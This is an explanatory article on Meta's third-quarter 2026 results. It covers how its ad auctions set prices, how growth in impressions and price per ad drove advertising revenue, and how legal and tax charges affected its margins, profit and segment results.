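# Meta's advertising business and revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026

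## How Meta sells advertising and reports its results

Meta Platforms is an American technology company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Most people use these apps for free, and Meta makes its money by selling ads shown to them. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion of revenue between July and September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). When Meta reported these results, Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, said the core business was strong. Meta credits artificial intelligence (AI) with improving what its users see and which ads they get. But operating profit fell 37% from a year earlier, and Meta spent more on servers, data centers and other long-lived assets than its operations generated in cash. To judge how strong the advertising business is, and how much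 AI has contributed, readers need to know how Meta sells ads and accounts for the money.

### Who buys the ads and what they pay for

Anyone with something to sell can advertise on Meta's apps, and a great many small firms do. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that 9 million small businesses use at least one of the company's AI tools for making ads. The chief financial officer, Susan Li, gave the example of Underneat, an online clothing brand in India. App developers, employers, landlords and lenders advertise too. Rijo (2026) reported in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* that online commerce led the growth in advertising in the third quarter.

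According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), an advertiser starts by choosing an objective, an audience and the content of the ad. The objective might be website visits or app downloads. The audience can be as broad as an age group in one country or as narrow as people who have already visited the advertiser's site. Many advertisers now leave much of this to Meta's Advantage+ tools, which can choose the audience, placement and budget. Li said revenue through these tools was running at more than $75 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. That was roughly a third of Meta's ad revenue at the time.

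Meta usually bills by the ad impression, which is one showing of one ad to one person. Advertisers more often want a conversion, which is an action someone takes after the ad appears, such as buying a product or installing an app. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for advertisers, gives the example of a company promoting an app. The company can set reach as its goal and spend about $10 for 1,000 views by different people in a day, or set installations as its goal and spend about $10 on each one. Meta bills by the impression in both cases, but when the goal is installations, its system looks for people who are likely to install the app.

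This arrangement is called optimized cost per mille, where "mille" means a thousand impressions. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* explains that the software bids high for an impression that seems likely to produce the chosen action and low for one that does not. Advertisers can also pay per action, in which case Meta bears the cost of a bad prediction. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that Meta's ad systems are ones "where businesses only pay us when we achieve results for them", which is accurate for payment per action. Advertisers who pay by the impression owe the money whether or not anybody buys, although according to Meta's guide the actual cost per result is usually near or below the amount bid.

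### How an ad wins a slot

When someone scrolling through Instagram is about to reach an ad slot, Meta's system gathers the ads whose advertisers have chosen an audience that includes that person. A retrieval stage cuts millions of candidates to a short list. Ranking models then predict how the person would respond to each ad on the list, and an auction picks the winner. A large model called GEM trains the smaller models that select the ads. Meta holds a new auction for every impression, according to *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025), so who sees an ad depends on the models' predictions as well as the advertiser's choice of audience.

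The winner is the ad with the highest "total value". Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the rule as a formula:

**Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score**

The bid is the amount the advertiser would pay for one action, such as a purchase. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will take that action. Multiplying the two gives the value of one impression to the advertiser, if the prediction is right. The quality score draws on feedback from people who have viewed or hidden the ad, and on signs of low quality such as sensational wording.

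In this example, two advertisers who both want purchases compete for the same slot. The numbers are invented, and the quality scores are in dollars for simplicity.

| | Shoe shop | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Bid for one purchase | $20.00 | $12.00 |
| Estimated action rate | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Bid × estimated action rate | $0.010 | $0.018 |
| Ad quality score | $0.002 | $0.001 |
| Total value | $0.012 | $0.019 |

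The bookshop wins, although it bid $8 less and has the lower quality score, because the model estimates that this person is three times as likely to buy a book as a pair of shoes.

The bookshop pays less than its full bid. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of advertising measurement on Facebook, describes Meta's system as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum needed to win. Here the bookshop has to match a total value of 1.2 cents, and its quality score supplies 0.1 cents, so it pays 1.1 cents for the impression. A thousand impressions at that price would cost $11 and produce one or two sales, at an average advertising cost of about $7.33 per sale.

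If Meta then installs a more accurate model, which estimates the shoe shop's chance of a sale at 0.08%, the shoe shop's total value rises to 1.8 cents. The bookshop still wins, but it now pays 1.7 cents for an impression that cost 1.1 cents before, even though neither shop has changed its bid. If the new model had estimated the chance at 0.02% instead, the price would have fallen to half a cent. Better prediction can therefore raise or lower the price of a given impression. If it reliably raises Meta's revenue, that is more likely because advertisers get more sales for their money and respond by bidding more or increasing their budgets.

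The average price per ad that Meta reports each quarter is its advertising revenue divided by the number of impressions. The price of each ad is set in these auctions rather than taken from a price list. The supply of impressions depends on how much people use the apps and on the ad load, which is the share of what a user sees that is advertising and which Meta adjusts.

The formula is public but its inputs are not, and Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all of them. Advertisers generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them, and Meta does not report the bids or the cost of reaching individual users. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) explains that a further adjustment, pacing, changes an ad's total value so that a campaign does not spend its whole budget in a few days.

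Imana and colleagues also measured how one such unseen adjustment affected costs. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads, Meta built a system that alters bids so that the people who see an ad resemble, by gender and estimated race, the people eligible to see it. Meta later extended it to job and credit ads. The researchers ran pairs of identical ads, one with the adjustment and one without, and found that the adjusted ads reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. An outsider who sees only that the average price per ad has risen cannot tell whether advertisers bid more, the models' predictions changed, or Meta altered something else in the auction.

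### The accounts and where they appear

Meta reports results for two segments. Family of Apps covers Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and related services, and Reality Labs covers headsets, glasses and their software. In the third quarter of 2026, Family of Apps had revenue of $64.16 billion and an operating profit of $17.12 billion, while Reality Labs had revenue of $443 million and an operating loss of $4.13 billion. These figures come from *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Family of Apps revenue includes advertising and about $1.1 billion from other sources, including subscriptions and the fees businesses pay to send messages on WhatsApp. Meta publishes advertising revenue but reports profit only for the whole segment, so people outside the company can't calculate exactly how much profit the ads make.

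Investors first see a quarter's results in Meta's earnings release. It contains revenue, costs, profit and cash flow, a forecast, and operating figures such as daily active people, which is Meta's estimate of how many people use at least one of its apps on an average day. Meta's management prepares the release, and no outside accountant has to approve it. Its less prominent passages can be important. In the release for the third quarter of 2025, Meta (2025) warned that trials over harm to young people "may ultimately result in a material loss". A year later, the accounts included a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with state attorneys general over teen mental health.

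The Form 10-Q is the longer report that listed American companies must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, after each of the first three quarters of the year. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for January to March has full financial statements, a note on forward-looking statements and a section on the limitations of the company's key metrics. The contents page labels the financial statements "unaudited", but SEC rules require an independent accounting firm to review them before filing. A review is much less thorough than an audit and consists mainly of questioning management and looking for figures that seem out of line. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must also certify the filing. The financial statements get a full audit once a year, for the annual report, but that audit does not cover daily active people, ad impressions or the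 average price per ad.

A 10-Q can also contain information that the release leaves out. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that, hours before the October results, a New Mexico judge had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained Facebook users' data. Rijo found in the 10-Q that Meta had recorded a reserve of undisclosed size against the penalty and that its AI commitments had reached $454.52 billion.

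Meta's executives also hold a call with financial analysts on the afternoon of the release to explain the results. In July, Li attributed a 12% rise in the average price per ad to better ad performance, a better economy than a year before and exchange rates, partly offset by growth in lower-priced impressions. She did not say how much each had contributed. She also credited new AI models with percentage gains in clicks and conversions, but did not give the size or length of the tests behind those figures. On the October call, Zuckerberg announced that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's personal AI agent (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Auditors do not check these remarks, though securities law forbids executives from knowingly misleading investors.

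The release and the call both include some figures that do not follow US accounting rules. One is free cash flow, which Meta defines as cash from operations minus capital expenditure and principal payments on finance leases. Another is operating income without the settlement charge, which was $22.88 billion for the third quarter, compared with $12.99 billion under the rules. Companies must show how they get from the official number to the adjusted one, but they have considerable freedom in what they adjust for.

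### "The core business is strong"

Zuckerberg's remark is a prepared statement from the top of the release, *Meta Reports Third Quarter 2026 Results* (Meta, 2026). He began with "major milestones" toward "personal superintelligence for everyone", including the launch of Muse and of Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model (one meant to compete with the industry's most capable). He then said, "Our investments are paying off, the core business is strong ..."

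Judging by Zuckerberg's earlier usage, "core business" most probably means Meta's existing apps and the advertising on them. It is not an accounting term and does not exactly match either segment. In the July release, Meta (2026) quoted him as saying that AI was "accelerating our core business today"; he mentioned the next generation of products and sales to enterprises separately. On the call that day, he illustrated the core business with people's experience of the apps and results for advertisers, and described personal agents and the sale of computing power as newer opportunities. The meaning of "strong" is less clear.

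He may have meant only that advertising revenue is growing fast. It was 26% higher than a year earlier. If so, the relevant figures are the number of impressions and the average price per ad. Neither measures costs, and a company can increase its sales quickly by increasing its spending even faster.

Or he may have meant that the apps are highly profitable, which a business can be while hardly growing. The usual measure is the operating margin, which is operating income as a percentage of revenue. The margin depends a good deal on whether it includes legal charges. An analyst might exclude the teen mental health settlement as a one-off, or include it on the view that lawsuits over the apps' effects are a regular cost of running them.

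A third possibility is that the apps generate enough cash to pay for Meta's AI program. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta's advertising engine keeps pace with its AI build-out*, interpreted the quarter in roughly this way, writing that advertising was growing "fast enough to carry" a building program that few other technology companies can match in size. Profit is a poor guide to whether the apps can fund the program, because it records costs at different times from the payments. Meta pays for a server when it buys it but spreads the expense over the years of use. The $9.89 billion settlement charge reduced profit in a single quarter, but Gerut reported that Meta will pay the states over a decade. A better test is to compare cash from operations with capital expenditure. Meta publishes both only for the company as a whole, so the figure for cash from operations shows what the apps bring in minus what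 Reality Labs uses.

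## Revenue, ad impressions and price per ad

Meta's revenue rose 26%, from $51.24 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $64.60 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Advertising accounted for $12.98 billion of the $13.36 billion increase.

Exchange rates had little effect on Meta's growth. Many advertisers pay Meta in currencies other than the dollar, so a weaker dollar raises its reported growth. To remove this effect, Meta recalculates its revenue at the exchange rates of a year earlier. Revenue and ad revenue also both grew 26% on that basis, according to the Chinese translation of the October call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

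App revenue from sources other than advertising grew 59% to $1.1 billion, which is still so small that doubling it would add less than two percentage points to Meta's total revenue growth. Reality Labs revenue fell 6% to $443 million because lower sales of Quest virtual reality headsets outweighed strong growth in AI glasses. The year-earlier figure was also unusually high because retailers had bought their holiday stock of headsets early, which moved some revenue into the third quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2025).

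### Volume and price

Ad impressions rose 10% and the average price per ad rose 14%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings* (2026). Since the average price is ad revenue divided by impressions, multiplying the two growth factors gives the growth in ad revenue:

**1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254**

That gives growth of 25.4%, but ad revenue grew 25.9%. Rounding can account for the gap, since Meta publishes both changes as whole percentages. For instance, if impressions had risen 10.4%, the result would be 25.9%.

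Higher prices contributed more to Meta's ad revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 than additional impressions did. Meta earned $50.08 billion from ads in the third quarter of 2025. Showing 10% more ads at 2025 prices would have added about $5 billion, and charging 14% more for the 2025 number of ads would have added about $7 billion. The remaining $1 billion or so of the increase comes from charging the higher price on the additional ads, and from rounding.

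A year earlier, impressions grew faster than the price per ad, at 14% compared with 10%, and ad revenue grew by the same 26%. Over the two years, impressions and price each rose about 25%, so they contributed about equally to Meta's ad growth since 2024.

The table covers the five quarters from the third quarter of 2025. All percentages are changes from a year earlier. The last row, calculated from Meta's figures, divides the growth in impressions by the growth in daily active people.

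| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.24bn | $59.89bn | $56.31bn | $60.80bn | $64.60bn |
| Revenue growth | 26% | 24% | 33% | 28% | 26% |
| Revenue growth at constant exchange rates | 25% | 23% | 29% | 27% | 26% |
| Ad revenue | $50.08bn | $58.14bn | $55.02bn | $59.36bn | $63.06bn |
| Ad revenue growth | 26% | 24% | 33% | 27% | 26% |
| Ad revenue growth at constant exchange rates | 25% | 23% | 29% | 26% | 26% |
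| Ad impressions | +14% | +18% | +19% | +14% | +10% |
| Average price per ad | +10% | +6% | +12% | +12% | +14% |
| Daily active people | 3.54bn | 3.58bn | 3.56bn | 3.60bn | 3.64bn |
| Growth in daily active people | 8% | 7% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Ads per person (approximate) | +6% | +10% | +14% | +11% | +7% |

### Where the additional impressions came from

Meta can increase ad impressions by reaching more people or showing each person more ads. Daily active people averaged 3.64 billion in September 2026, 3% more than a year before. If 3% more people saw 10% more ads in total, each person saw about 7% more on average (1.10 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.07).

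This is an estimate, because Meta counts daily active people over the last month of the quarter but impressions over all three months, and both growth rates are rounded. The count of daily active people also includes those who open WhatsApp to send messages and see hardly any ads, so the increase for someone who scrolls through Instagram every day could be quite different.

Impressions grew more slowly than in the third quarter of 2025 because year-over-year growth in daily active people fell from 8% to 3%. Growth in ads per person rose slightly, from about 6% to about 7%. The slowdown since the first quarter of 2026 came mostly from ads per person, where growth halved from about 14% to about 7%, while growth in daily active people slipped from 4% to 3%.

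The audience probably can't grow fast for much longer. Meta's apps already reach more than 40% of the world's population on an average day, and China, with about a sixth of the world's people, blocks them. Xinhua reported that the audience grew by about 100 million people over the year, including 40 million since June. In the first quarter it fell by about 20 million from the quarter before, which Meta (2026) attributed to internet disruptions in Iran and a restriction on WhatsApp in Russia. Impressions grew 19% that quarter, the fastest rate of the five, so losing those users seems to have had little effect on the number of ads Meta showed.

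On the October call, Li attributed the growth in impressions to more users, heavier use of the apps and changes to ad load. She said time per person had grown by a double-digit percentage on Instagram, to a record, and by more than 20% on Threads, Meta's text-based social network. Time spent on Reels, Meta's short videos, had also grown by a double-digit percentage on Facebook.

Those increases are large enough that ads per person might have risen 7% with no change in ad load. But ads don't rise in proportion to time, because a minute of video may have room for fewer ads than a minute of scrolling past photos. Li said that changes to ad load contributed, but she didn't say how much, and Meta doesn't publish its ad load or the number of minutes people spend in its apps.

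More time spent on Meta's apps and a higher ad load both appear in the accounts as more impressions, but the balance between them matters for judging the business. People who choose to spend longer on Instagram presumably like it more than they did, or at least find it harder to put down. A higher ad load earns more from the attention Meta already has, but people may use the apps less if the company shows too many ads.

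Meta also publishes average revenue per person, which is the quarter's Family of Apps revenue divided by the average of the number of daily active people at the start and end of the quarter. It rose 22.5%, from $14.46 to $17.72, according to *A daily scroll through Meta's apps generates $17.72 in quarterly revenue* (Rojas, 2026). Roughly a third of the increase came from showing each person more ads, and most of the rest came from the higher average price per ad. Rojas attributed the increase to sharper ad targeting and higher auction prices, which leaves out the number of ads.

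### Why a higher price need not mean a more expensive sale

A 14% rise in the price of an ad sounds like bad news for advertisers. For those who want sales, however, the cost that matters is the cost per conversion, and it can stay the same while the price per ad goes up. The two are related as follows:

**Average price per ad = conversions per impression × cost per conversion**

If a shop pays $20 in advertising for each sale, and 1,000 impressions produce one sale on average, Meta earns $20 from those impressions. If Meta gets better at choosing who sees the ad, 1,000 impressions might produce 1.1 sales. Meta would then earn $22, so the average price per ad would rise 10%, but the shop would still pay $20 per sale.

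Competition between advertisers would keep the cost at $20, because a shop that still offered only the old price per impression would lose the auction to another. Much of the benefit of better prediction then goes to Meta as a higher price per impression, and advertisers benefit mainly by making more sales at a cost they already found acceptable. The split depends on how hard advertisers compete for the same people.

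The 14% increase in price per ad in the third quarter could have affected advertisers in very different ways. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. In each row, the price of 1,000 impressions rises from $20.00 to $22.80.

| What changed | Conversions per 1,000 impressions | Cost per conversion | Price of 1,000 impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
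| Only the conversion rate | 1.14 | $20.00 | $22.80 |
| Only the cost per conversion | 1.00 | $22.80 | $22.80 |
| Some of each | 1.07 | $21.31 | $22.80 |

Meta does not publish an average conversion rate or cost per conversion for all its advertisers, so nobody outside the company can tell which row is most accurate. Meta has reported gains in conversions from its tests of particular models, but those tests do not show how the average advertiser's results changed over a year.

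Conversion rates can rise even if Meta's AI has not improved, because people buy more readily when they have more money to spend. A stronger economy can also raise the cost per conversion, because shops can afford to pay more to win a customer they expect to spend more or come back. Li attributed the 14% rise to better ad performance and a stronger economy than a year before, again without saying how much each had contributed. Her explanation is consistent with either AI or the economy having accounted for most of the rise.

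In July she had also listed exchange rates among the causes. They affect how many dollars Meta receives for an ad but not how many ads it shows, so they affect only the average price. The reported price increases over the last four quarters were 6%, 12%, 12% and 14%. At constant exchange rates they were roughly 5%, 8%, 11% and 14%, which is a steadier acceleration.

The price of an ad has been rising faster each quarter. Some of this acceleration may come from slower growth in impressions rather than from the new AI models that Meta introduced over the same period. Impression growth slowed for much of that time, from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 10% in the third. When Meta adds fewer new slots, advertisers have to compete harder for the existing ones. And if the slots it held back from adding were mostly cheap ones, the average price would rise faster for that reason alone.

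### Regions and formats

Worldwide averages combine very different markets. Meta's revenue from users in the United States and Canada was $28.91 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 32.9%, according to an analyst's breakdown that Rojas cited. If that is right, revenue from the rest of the world grew about 21%, and North America supplied more than half of the company's growth. Meta attributes its higher revenue in North America and Europe to larger, more mature online advertising markets.

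PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reported that in the second quarter the average price per ad rose 20% in the US and Canada but only 1% in Asia-Pacific. Impressions rose 9% in the US and Canada, 13% in Europe and 17% in Asia-Pacific. Multiplying the changes in price and volume implies that ad revenue grew about 31% in the US and Canada, mostly from price, and about 18% in Asia-Pacific, nearly all from volume.

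The worldwide average increase for that quarter, 12%, therefore described neither market well. A shop selling to Americans paid 20% more per impression, on average, than a year earlier, so its advertising cost per sale rose unless its ads also produced about 20% more sales per impression. A shop selling to people in Asia paid about the same per impression as before, on average, so any improvement in its conversion rate would have lowered its advertising cost per sale.

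The regional gap is also a reason to be cautious about crediting AI for the higher prices. Meta uses many of the same models around the world, so if better prediction were the main cause, prices in Asia-Pacific would probably have risen by more than 1%. A stronger American economy, or more intense competition among American advertisers, would explain the pattern more easily.

But the Asian figure may be low for a reason unrelated to how well the ads work. Li said in both July and October that impressions had grown strongly in regions and parts of the apps that earn less per ad, and that this had held back the average price. The effect can be surprisingly large. Imagine that Meta shows 100 ads in a rich country at 4 cents each and 100 in a poorer one at 1 cent each. The average price is 2.5 cents. The next year, the price rises 10% in both countries, the number of ads stays the same in the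 rich country, and it rises 30% in the poorer one:

| | Ads, first year | Price | Ads, second year | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich country | 100 | 4.0 cents | 100 | 4.4 cents |
| Poorer country | 100 | 1.0 cent | 130 | 1.1 cents |
| Both | 200 | 2.50 cents | 230 | 2.53 cents |

The average rises by just over 1%, although every advertiser pays 10% more. Asia-Pacific includes both Japan and Bangladesh, so something similar could easily have happened within the region. Exchange rates may also have contributed.

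Shifts in use between parts of the apps can have the same effect. As Rojas noted, Meta warns in its filings that Reels earns less than the main feed and Stories (posts that disappear after a day), and that it expects this to continue. When people move from the feed to Reels, the average price per ad can fall even if ads in both places are becoming more expensive. Growth in video on Instagram and Facebook has probably held the average down this way. If so, the price of a comparable ad rose by more than 14% in the third quarter.

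### Whether growth is slowing

Meta's total revenue grew 33% in the first quarter of 2026, 28% in the second and 26% in the third. More than half of this slowdown came from exchange rates. A weaker dollar added about four percentage points to growth in the first quarter, one in the second and almost nothing in the third. At constant exchange rates, total revenue growth slowed from 29% to 27% and then to 26%, while advertising revenue grew 26% in both the second and third quarters.

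Growth in ad impressions fell by nine percentage points between the first and third quarters, but faster growth in the price per ad made up for most of the effect on revenue. Advertisers can keep paying more per impression as long as each impression keeps bringing in more sales. The price increases are less likely to last if advertisers are paying more because ad slots have become scarce or because the economy is doing well.

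Meta's third-quarter revenue was about 2% higher than analysts had predicted. Their average forecast was $63.34 billion according to Veiga and $63.37 billion according to Xinhua. Revenue was also $600 million above the top of the $61 billion to $64 billion range that Meta (2026) had predicted in July. That forecast assumed exchange rates would reduce growth by about one percentage point, which is worth about $500 million. Had exchange rates moved as Meta assumed, revenue would have been close to the top of the range.

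Judging by the last four quarters, Meta's revenue normally comes in near the top of its forecast range. Each quarter's forecast comes from the previous quarter's earnings release.

| Quarter | Meta's forecast | Actual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $56bn to $59bn | $59.89bn |
| Q1 2026 | $53.5bn to $56.5bn | $56.31bn |
| Q2 2026 | $58bn to $61bn | $60.80bn |
| Q3 2026 | $61bn to $64bn | $64.60bn |

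Revenue exceeded the top of Meta's forecast range in two quarters and fell short of it by no more than $200 million in the other two. Companies have good reason to forecast cautiously because their share prices tend to fall when they miss a forecast. Exchange rates also contributed to some of the better results. Even so, the top of Meta's range has recently been a better guide to revenue than the middle.

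Meta expects revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. That would be 22% to 27% more than the $59.89 billion it reported for the same quarter of 2025 (Meta, 2026), with growth of 24% at the midpoint. Before the announcement, analysts had expected $73.65 billion, or growth of 23%. The slowdown since the start of the year would continue at the bottom of Meta's range, while growth would pick up slightly at the top.

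Advertising will have to supply nearly all of this, since Muse, the personal agent, had only just launched and its basic functions are free. Meta has a fairly easy comparison on price. The average price per ad rose only 6% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the smallest increase of the five quarters. The comparison will be harder in the first quarter of 2027, because a year earlier impressions rose 19%, the price per ad rose 12% and a weak dollar helped to lift revenue by a third.

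## Operating margin, profit and cash flow

Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Meta's revenue rose by $13.36 billion and its costs rose by $20.91 billion. Operating income therefore fell by $7.55 billion, from $20.54 billion to $12.99 billion, and the operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. The $9.89 billion charge for the August settlement with state attorneys general over teenagers' mental health made up almost half of the increase in costs.

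### The effect of the settlement charge

Meta's release gives the figures with the charge included. Subtracting $9.89 billion from costs gives the last two columns.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change | Q3 2026 without the charge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.24bn | $64.60bn | +26% | $64.60bn | +26% |
| Costs | $30.71bn | $51.61bn | +68% | $41.72bn | +36% |
| Operating income | $20.54bn | $12.99bn | −37% | $22.88bn | +11% |
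| Operating margin | 40.1% | 20.1% | −20.0 points | 35.4% | −4.7 points |

The charge took about 15 points off the margin. The margin fell by another 5 points or so because the rest of Meta's costs grew 36% while revenue grew 26%. If those costs had grown only as fast as revenue, they would have been about $3 billion lower and the margin excluding the charge would have stayed at 40%.

Excluding the charge, Meta's costs rose by $11.02 billion while its revenue rose by $13.36 billion, so each additional dollar of revenue added about 18 cents to operating income. A year earlier, Meta earned an average of 40 cents in operating income per dollar of revenue.

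Meta may record more charges from the same settlement. It could pay 52 attorneys general up to $18.59 billion, nearly twice the charge, according to its quarterly filing as reported in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026). Gerut reported that the total depends on cooperation from TikTok and YouTube. US accounting rules require a company to record a legal loss once the loss is probable and the company can estimate it, so Meta has presumably left out payments that depend on its rivals' actions. It may also have reduced the recorded amount because some payments are years away.

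### What the other costs were

Apart from legal costs, Li attributed the increase to infrastructure and third-party AI tokens, according to Eastmoney's translation of the October call. Infrastructure includes cloud services rented from other companies, depreciation, and running Meta's own data centers. Tokens are the short pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Meta is therefore paying for other companies' models while also spending heavily on its own. Li did not give an amount for any of these items.

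杨 reported a gross profit of $51.23 billion, which implies that the cost of revenue, mainly the cost of running the apps and delivering the ads, was $13.37 billion, up 45% from a year earlier. Excluding the settlement charge, all other costs, such as research, marketing and administration, rose 32%. On this rough breakdown, the cost of revenue accounts for nearly 3 of the 5 points of margin that Meta lost for reasons other than the charge.

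Depreciation will keep rising for some time as new equipment comes into service, even if Meta stops increasing its capital expenditure. If Meta buys $10 billion of servers and expects to use them for five years, it records an expense of $500 million a quarter, starting when the servers go into use. In the second quarter of 2026, depreciation and amortization rose 46% from a year earlier to $6.36 billion, while capital expenditure was almost five times as large at $31.08 billion, according to Meta's July release. Most of the recent spending has therefore yet to reach the income statement.

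Meta had about 66,000 employees at the end of September, 16% fewer than a year earlier, after layoffs in May. The cuts may not have lowered its staff costs, however. Share-based compensation rose 58% in the second quarter, to $7.66 billion. On the July earnings call, Meta's finance chief attributed the growth in pay, excluding severance, to technical hires, particularly in AI.

### Unusual items in other quarters

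Removing a charge from one quarter can mislead if the quarters before and after it also contain charges. The table excludes the unusual operating costs for which Meta gave an amount.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $20.54bn | $24.75bn | $22.87bn | $18.78bn | $12.99bn |
| Operating margin | 40% | 41% | 41% | 31% | 20% |
| Unusual costs | Legal charges, amount not given | None highlighted | None highlighted | $3.58bn | $9.89bn |
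| Operating income without them | Above $20.54bn | $24.75bn | $22.87bn | $22.36bn | $22.88bn |
| Margin without them | Above 40% | 41% | 41% | 37% | 35% |

Meta reported an 8% fall in operating income for the second quarter of 2026. Without $2.40 billion of legal charges and $1.18 billion of severance pay, operating income would have risen 9%.

Even without the settlement charge, Meta's operating margin fell by about 5 points between the first and third quarters of 2026, a decline that the charge has tended to obscure. Quarterly revenue grew by $8.29 billion over that period, but costs excluding the charge grew by almost exactly the same amount, so operating income on this basis did not rise.

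The 11% rise over the year also slightly overstates growth, because the 2025 figure includes legal costs. On Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Li said legal charges were one reason costs had accelerated. Meta did not give an amount, but general and administrative costs, which normally include such charges, were about $850 million higher than in the previous quarter. If legal charges accounted for the whole increase, operating income without them grew about 7% over the year instead of 11%.

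The adjusted figure of $22.88 billion could also understate the underlying result. Meta has set aside an undisclosed sum against the $25 billion New Mexico penalty, and if it recorded any of that sum in the third quarter of 2026, the adjusted figure is still reduced by that amount.

The settlement concerns past conduct, so it makes sense to leave it out when judging whether the apps became less profitable over the summer. Spread evenly over ten years, the $9.89 billion would come to about $250 million a quarter, or 0.4 points of margin at current revenue. But legal charges in the second and third quarters of 2026 totaled $12.29 billion, and in every quarterly release since October 2025, Meta had warned investors about trials over harm to young people. The operating margin for the first nine months of the year fell from 41% in 2025 to 30% in 2026, or to 37% without those charges.

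### The forecast for the rest of 2026

Meta expects full-year costs of $175 billion to $179 billion. Without the settlement charge, the range is about $165 billion to $169 billion, the same as in July. The other costs that pulled down the third-quarter margin were therefore in line with Meta's plans.

In January, Meta (2026) forecast that its operating income in 2026 would exceed the $83.28 billion it earned in 2025, and it repeated the forecast in April and July. However, its October forecasts for revenue and costs imply operating income of $75.7 billion to $82.7 billion. Without the settlement charge, the range would be about $86 billion to $93 billion, and Meta would meet its original forecast.

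Meta's full-year cost forecast, minus its costs for the first nine months, implies costs of $48 billion to $52 billion in the fourth quarter. At the midpoints of its revenue and cost forecasts, Meta would make an operating profit of about $24.6 billion, slightly less than in the fourth quarter of 2025, on 24% more revenue. Its operating margin would be 33%, compared with 41% a year earlier. Since Meta did not mention another large legal charge in its forecast, the decline in margin would come almost entirely from the ordinary costs of the business and its AI program.

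### Why net income rose

Net income, which is profit after interest and tax, rose 264% from $2.71 billion to $9.86 billion, even though profit before tax fell 40%. Net income rose because an accounting charge had sharply reduced it in the third quarter of 2025.

That summer the United States passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax law that Meta expected to reduce its federal tax payments. But Meta had been carrying future tax deductions on its books as an asset, and because of a separate minimum tax on large corporations, it no longer expected to use many of them. It therefore recorded a non-cash tax charge of $15.93 billion, according to its release for that quarter. Without the charge, net income would have been $18.64 billion. A year later Meta earned $9.86 billion, 47% less than that adjusted figure.

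Removing both large charges gives a fairer comparison. Earnings per share (net income divided by the number of shares) would then have risen 2%, from $7.25 in the third quarter of 2025 to $7.40 in the third quarter of 2026. The reported figures were $1.05 and $3.83.

Adjusted operating income grew 11%, but most of that growth did not reach shareholders. Adjusted profit before tax rose only about 6%, partly because Meta had almost no income from investments and interest in 2026. In 2025 it had $1.13 billion, mainly because shares it owned had risen in value. The tax rate on adjusted profit also rose, from 14% to roughly 17%, while the number of shares barely changed.

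Meta's tax rate for the quarter was 24%, well above the 15% to 17% it had forecast, because it cannot deduct part of the settlement charge. The two earnings-per-share figures for 2026 imply that the charge reduced Meta's tax bill by about $700 million. A fully deductible charge of that size would have saved about $2 billion at the federal rate of 21%.

After new guidance from the US Treasury, Meta later reversed part of the 2025 tax charge, recording a tax benefit of $8.03 billion in the first quarter of 2026. It reported a 61% rise in net income for that quarter. Because these tax items affect net income but not operating income, operating income is for now a better guide to the business.

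### Which segment pays for frontier AI

Company-wide operating income includes Reality Labs' losses, so the Family of Apps results are a closer measure of what Zuckerberg calls the "core business". The next table uses segment figures from 杨 and Meta's 2025 release. Costs in the table are revenue minus operating income.

| | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Q3 2026 without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of Apps revenue | $50.77bn | $64.16bn | $64.16bn |
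| Family of Apps costs | $25.81bn | $47.04bn | $37.15bn |
| Family of Apps operating income | $24.97bn | $17.12bn | $27.01bn |
| Family of Apps margin | 49% | 27% | 42% |
| Reality Labs costs | $4.90bn | $4.57bn | $4.57bn |
| Reality Labs operating loss | $4.43bn | $4.13bn | $4.13bn |

The last column assumes that Meta assigned the whole settlement charge to Family of Apps. Most of the charge must be in that segment, because Reality Labs' total costs were less than half the charge.

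Reality Labs' costs fell by about $330 million over the year, so the segment did not contribute to the decline in Meta's margin. Excluding the charge, costs in Family of Apps rose 44%. Family of Apps' operating income rose 8%, and its margin fell 7 points, more than Meta's overall margin did.

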